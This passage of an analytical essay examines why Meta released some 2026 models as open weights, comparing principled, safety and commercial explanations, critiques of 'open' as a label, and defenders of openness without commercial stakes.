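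| Muse Wonder, closed, October 2026 | Does not fit | Fits, because it is Meta's most capable model | Fits |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Partly fits, because the licence limits hosts | Fits, because stronger Chinese models were available | Fits, because Wonder had replaced it |

Principle is the weakest explanation for Meta's open releases. If Meta wanted above all to stop a few companies from controlling the best AI, it would publish its best models, but in 2026 it published only weaker or older ones. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). OpenAI and Google have a similar practice.

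Meta took some of the steps that a cautious developer would take before releasing Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training before publishing it and found that it met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. The added risk was also limited because anyone could already download Kimi K3, which had scored 85 on a coding test on which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4.

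But caution explains two details poorly. The first is Meta's decision to close Spark in April. *Life After Llama* reported that Spark fell short in coding and agentic work, the abilities most relevant to hacking, so it was unlikely to cross a new threshold of danger. Meta might still have wanted more time for testing, which would be a good reason, but that wouldn't explain why it had published earlier models more quickly.

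The second detail is in the licence for Muse Spark Open, which requires a separate agreement with Meta for any company that sells the model as a hosted service and has taken in more than $20 million over 12 months. This protects Meta's sales, because Meta can refuse large hosts or charge them, and so limit the competition among hosts that makes open-weight models cheap. It does nothing for safety, because an attacker can download the weights without a contract.

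Meta's market position therefore explains its choices better than Zuckerberg's principles do, and somewhat better than caution does, though it would have been less useful for forecasting them. An observer in 2024 who knew only that Meta made its money from advertising would have expected it to keep publishing its best models. To predict otherwise, the observer would also have needed to know that Meta would start charging for them. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* describes this as a possible new source of revenue to pay for Meta's AI spending.

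Zuckerberg can sincerely want power over AI to be widely shared and still put Meta's income first when the two conflict. He had allowed for this in his 2024 interview. But the same defence applies to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who can fear open weights and still prefer rules that suit their companies.

In August, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This could eventually provide better evidence. If the board stopped a profitable release, or insisted that a model was safe enough to publish when Meta wanted to keep selling it, outsiders could see whether Meta acted on the board's safety judgment or its own commercial interest.

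### "Open" as a label

Meta's releases also raise the question of what companies mean by openness when they defend it. *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024), published in *Nature*, argued that claims about "open" AI are often imprecise and draw attention away from how few companies dominate the industry. An earlier version, *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), found that the term is often "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor".

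Some critics of open-weight developers accept that openness has real benefits, because outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on an open system. But they argue that a small company with a copy of Llama still lacks the data, labour and computing power to train a successor, so it depends on Meta to publish one. The company's improvements may also help Meta, which can adopt useful work that outsiders do for free. On this view, publishing weights can widen access to AI without changing who controls its development.

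The licence for Llama 2 was one of their main examples. It shut out Meta's largest competitors and forbade anyone to use the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta still called Llama 2 open source, and the Open Source Initiative objected that these restrictions disqualified it. The Initiative's long-standing definition for software already ruled out limits on who may use a program, even if Meta could answer that nobody had yet agreed on a definition for AI. The first one came out in October 2024, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) note.

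Besides the clause on hosting, Riley reports that Muse Spark Open's licence forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses and requires products to display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence without these limits, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta gave the freer licence to the model that competes less with its paid ones.

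The old ban on learning from Llama 2's outputs is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's position in 2026. When American labs complained about distillation, he said it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Fortune, 2026). Meta's new licence is consistent with this principle, because it lets developers distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open. The change also suits Meta as it tries to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

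Calling a model "open" can have legal consequences, because a company that applies the word too broadly may also be trying to claim the European exemption for open models.

Whittaker's view is especially useful because she has criticised both sides. In 2023 she accused Big Tech of using fear of extinction to promote its products, and she, Widder and West have accused some of the same companies of using "open" in much the same way. They object to policymakers treating a corporate release as a remedy for corporate power, but they don't argue that open weights are too dangerous to publish.

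### Defenders without models to sell

The commercial explanation doesn't fit many other defenders of open weights. Ai2, the nonprofit behind Olmo, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, which gives away much of what a company would want to keep. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted researchers outside large companies to have language models to study. Its Pythia models, published in 2023, include copies saved at 154 points during training so researchers can follow how a model's abilities develop. A company trying to attract customers would have little use for most of those copies.

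EleutherAI's researchers also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the experiments on removing dangerous material from training data. An organisation that used openness as an excuse to ignore risk would probably not spend time looking for safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published.

Civil-society groups have defended openness while attacking the companies that benefit from it. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agreed with him that open-source AI is important. Lane thought shared access would help people protect systems such as voting and public benefits from AI-assisted hacking, but he warned that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta had designed.

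These groups do have some interests of their own. Academics need models for their research. Nvidia promised Ai2 $77 million in money and equipment in 2025, alongside $75 million from the US National Science Foundation, and EleutherAI's early donors included Hugging Face. A company can fund people who already agree with it, and critics say Open Philanthropy does the same with the safety researchers it supports. But in both cases the recipients often held their views before they got the money, and a grant doesn't give a university a share of a chip company's profits.

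### When both sides have a stake

Neither side can settle the argument by pointing to the other's interests. A legislator who dismissed every claim from a company with a stake in the outcome would have to ignore Anthropic on the dangers of open weights and Nvidia on their benefits, and would learn nothing from the companies that know most about the technology. A better response is to check claims most carefully when they serve the speaker's interests, and to give more weight to findings from methods that others can repeat.

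Both sides can have commercial interests without being equally right, and the truth need not lie halfway between them. Suppose the seller of a house says its foundations are sound, while a builder who hopes for the repair work says they are cracked. Both have a reason to exaggerate, but the foundations are either sound or cracked, and the buyer needs an inspection to find out. The builder's motive doesn't show that the seller is honest, and Meta's self-interest likewise doesn't clear OpenAI or Anthropic of using safety as a pretext.

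Anthropic has more to lose than Meta or Nvidia, because it gets almost all its revenue from AI tools, while Meta and Nvidia would survive a ban on open weights. But Meta has had far more money to spend on lobbying. The closed labs have asked for rules that would bind other developers, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence from them. The defenders of open weights mostly ask governments to leave developers alone, but if they underestimate the danger, some of the harm will fall on people who never chose to use their models.
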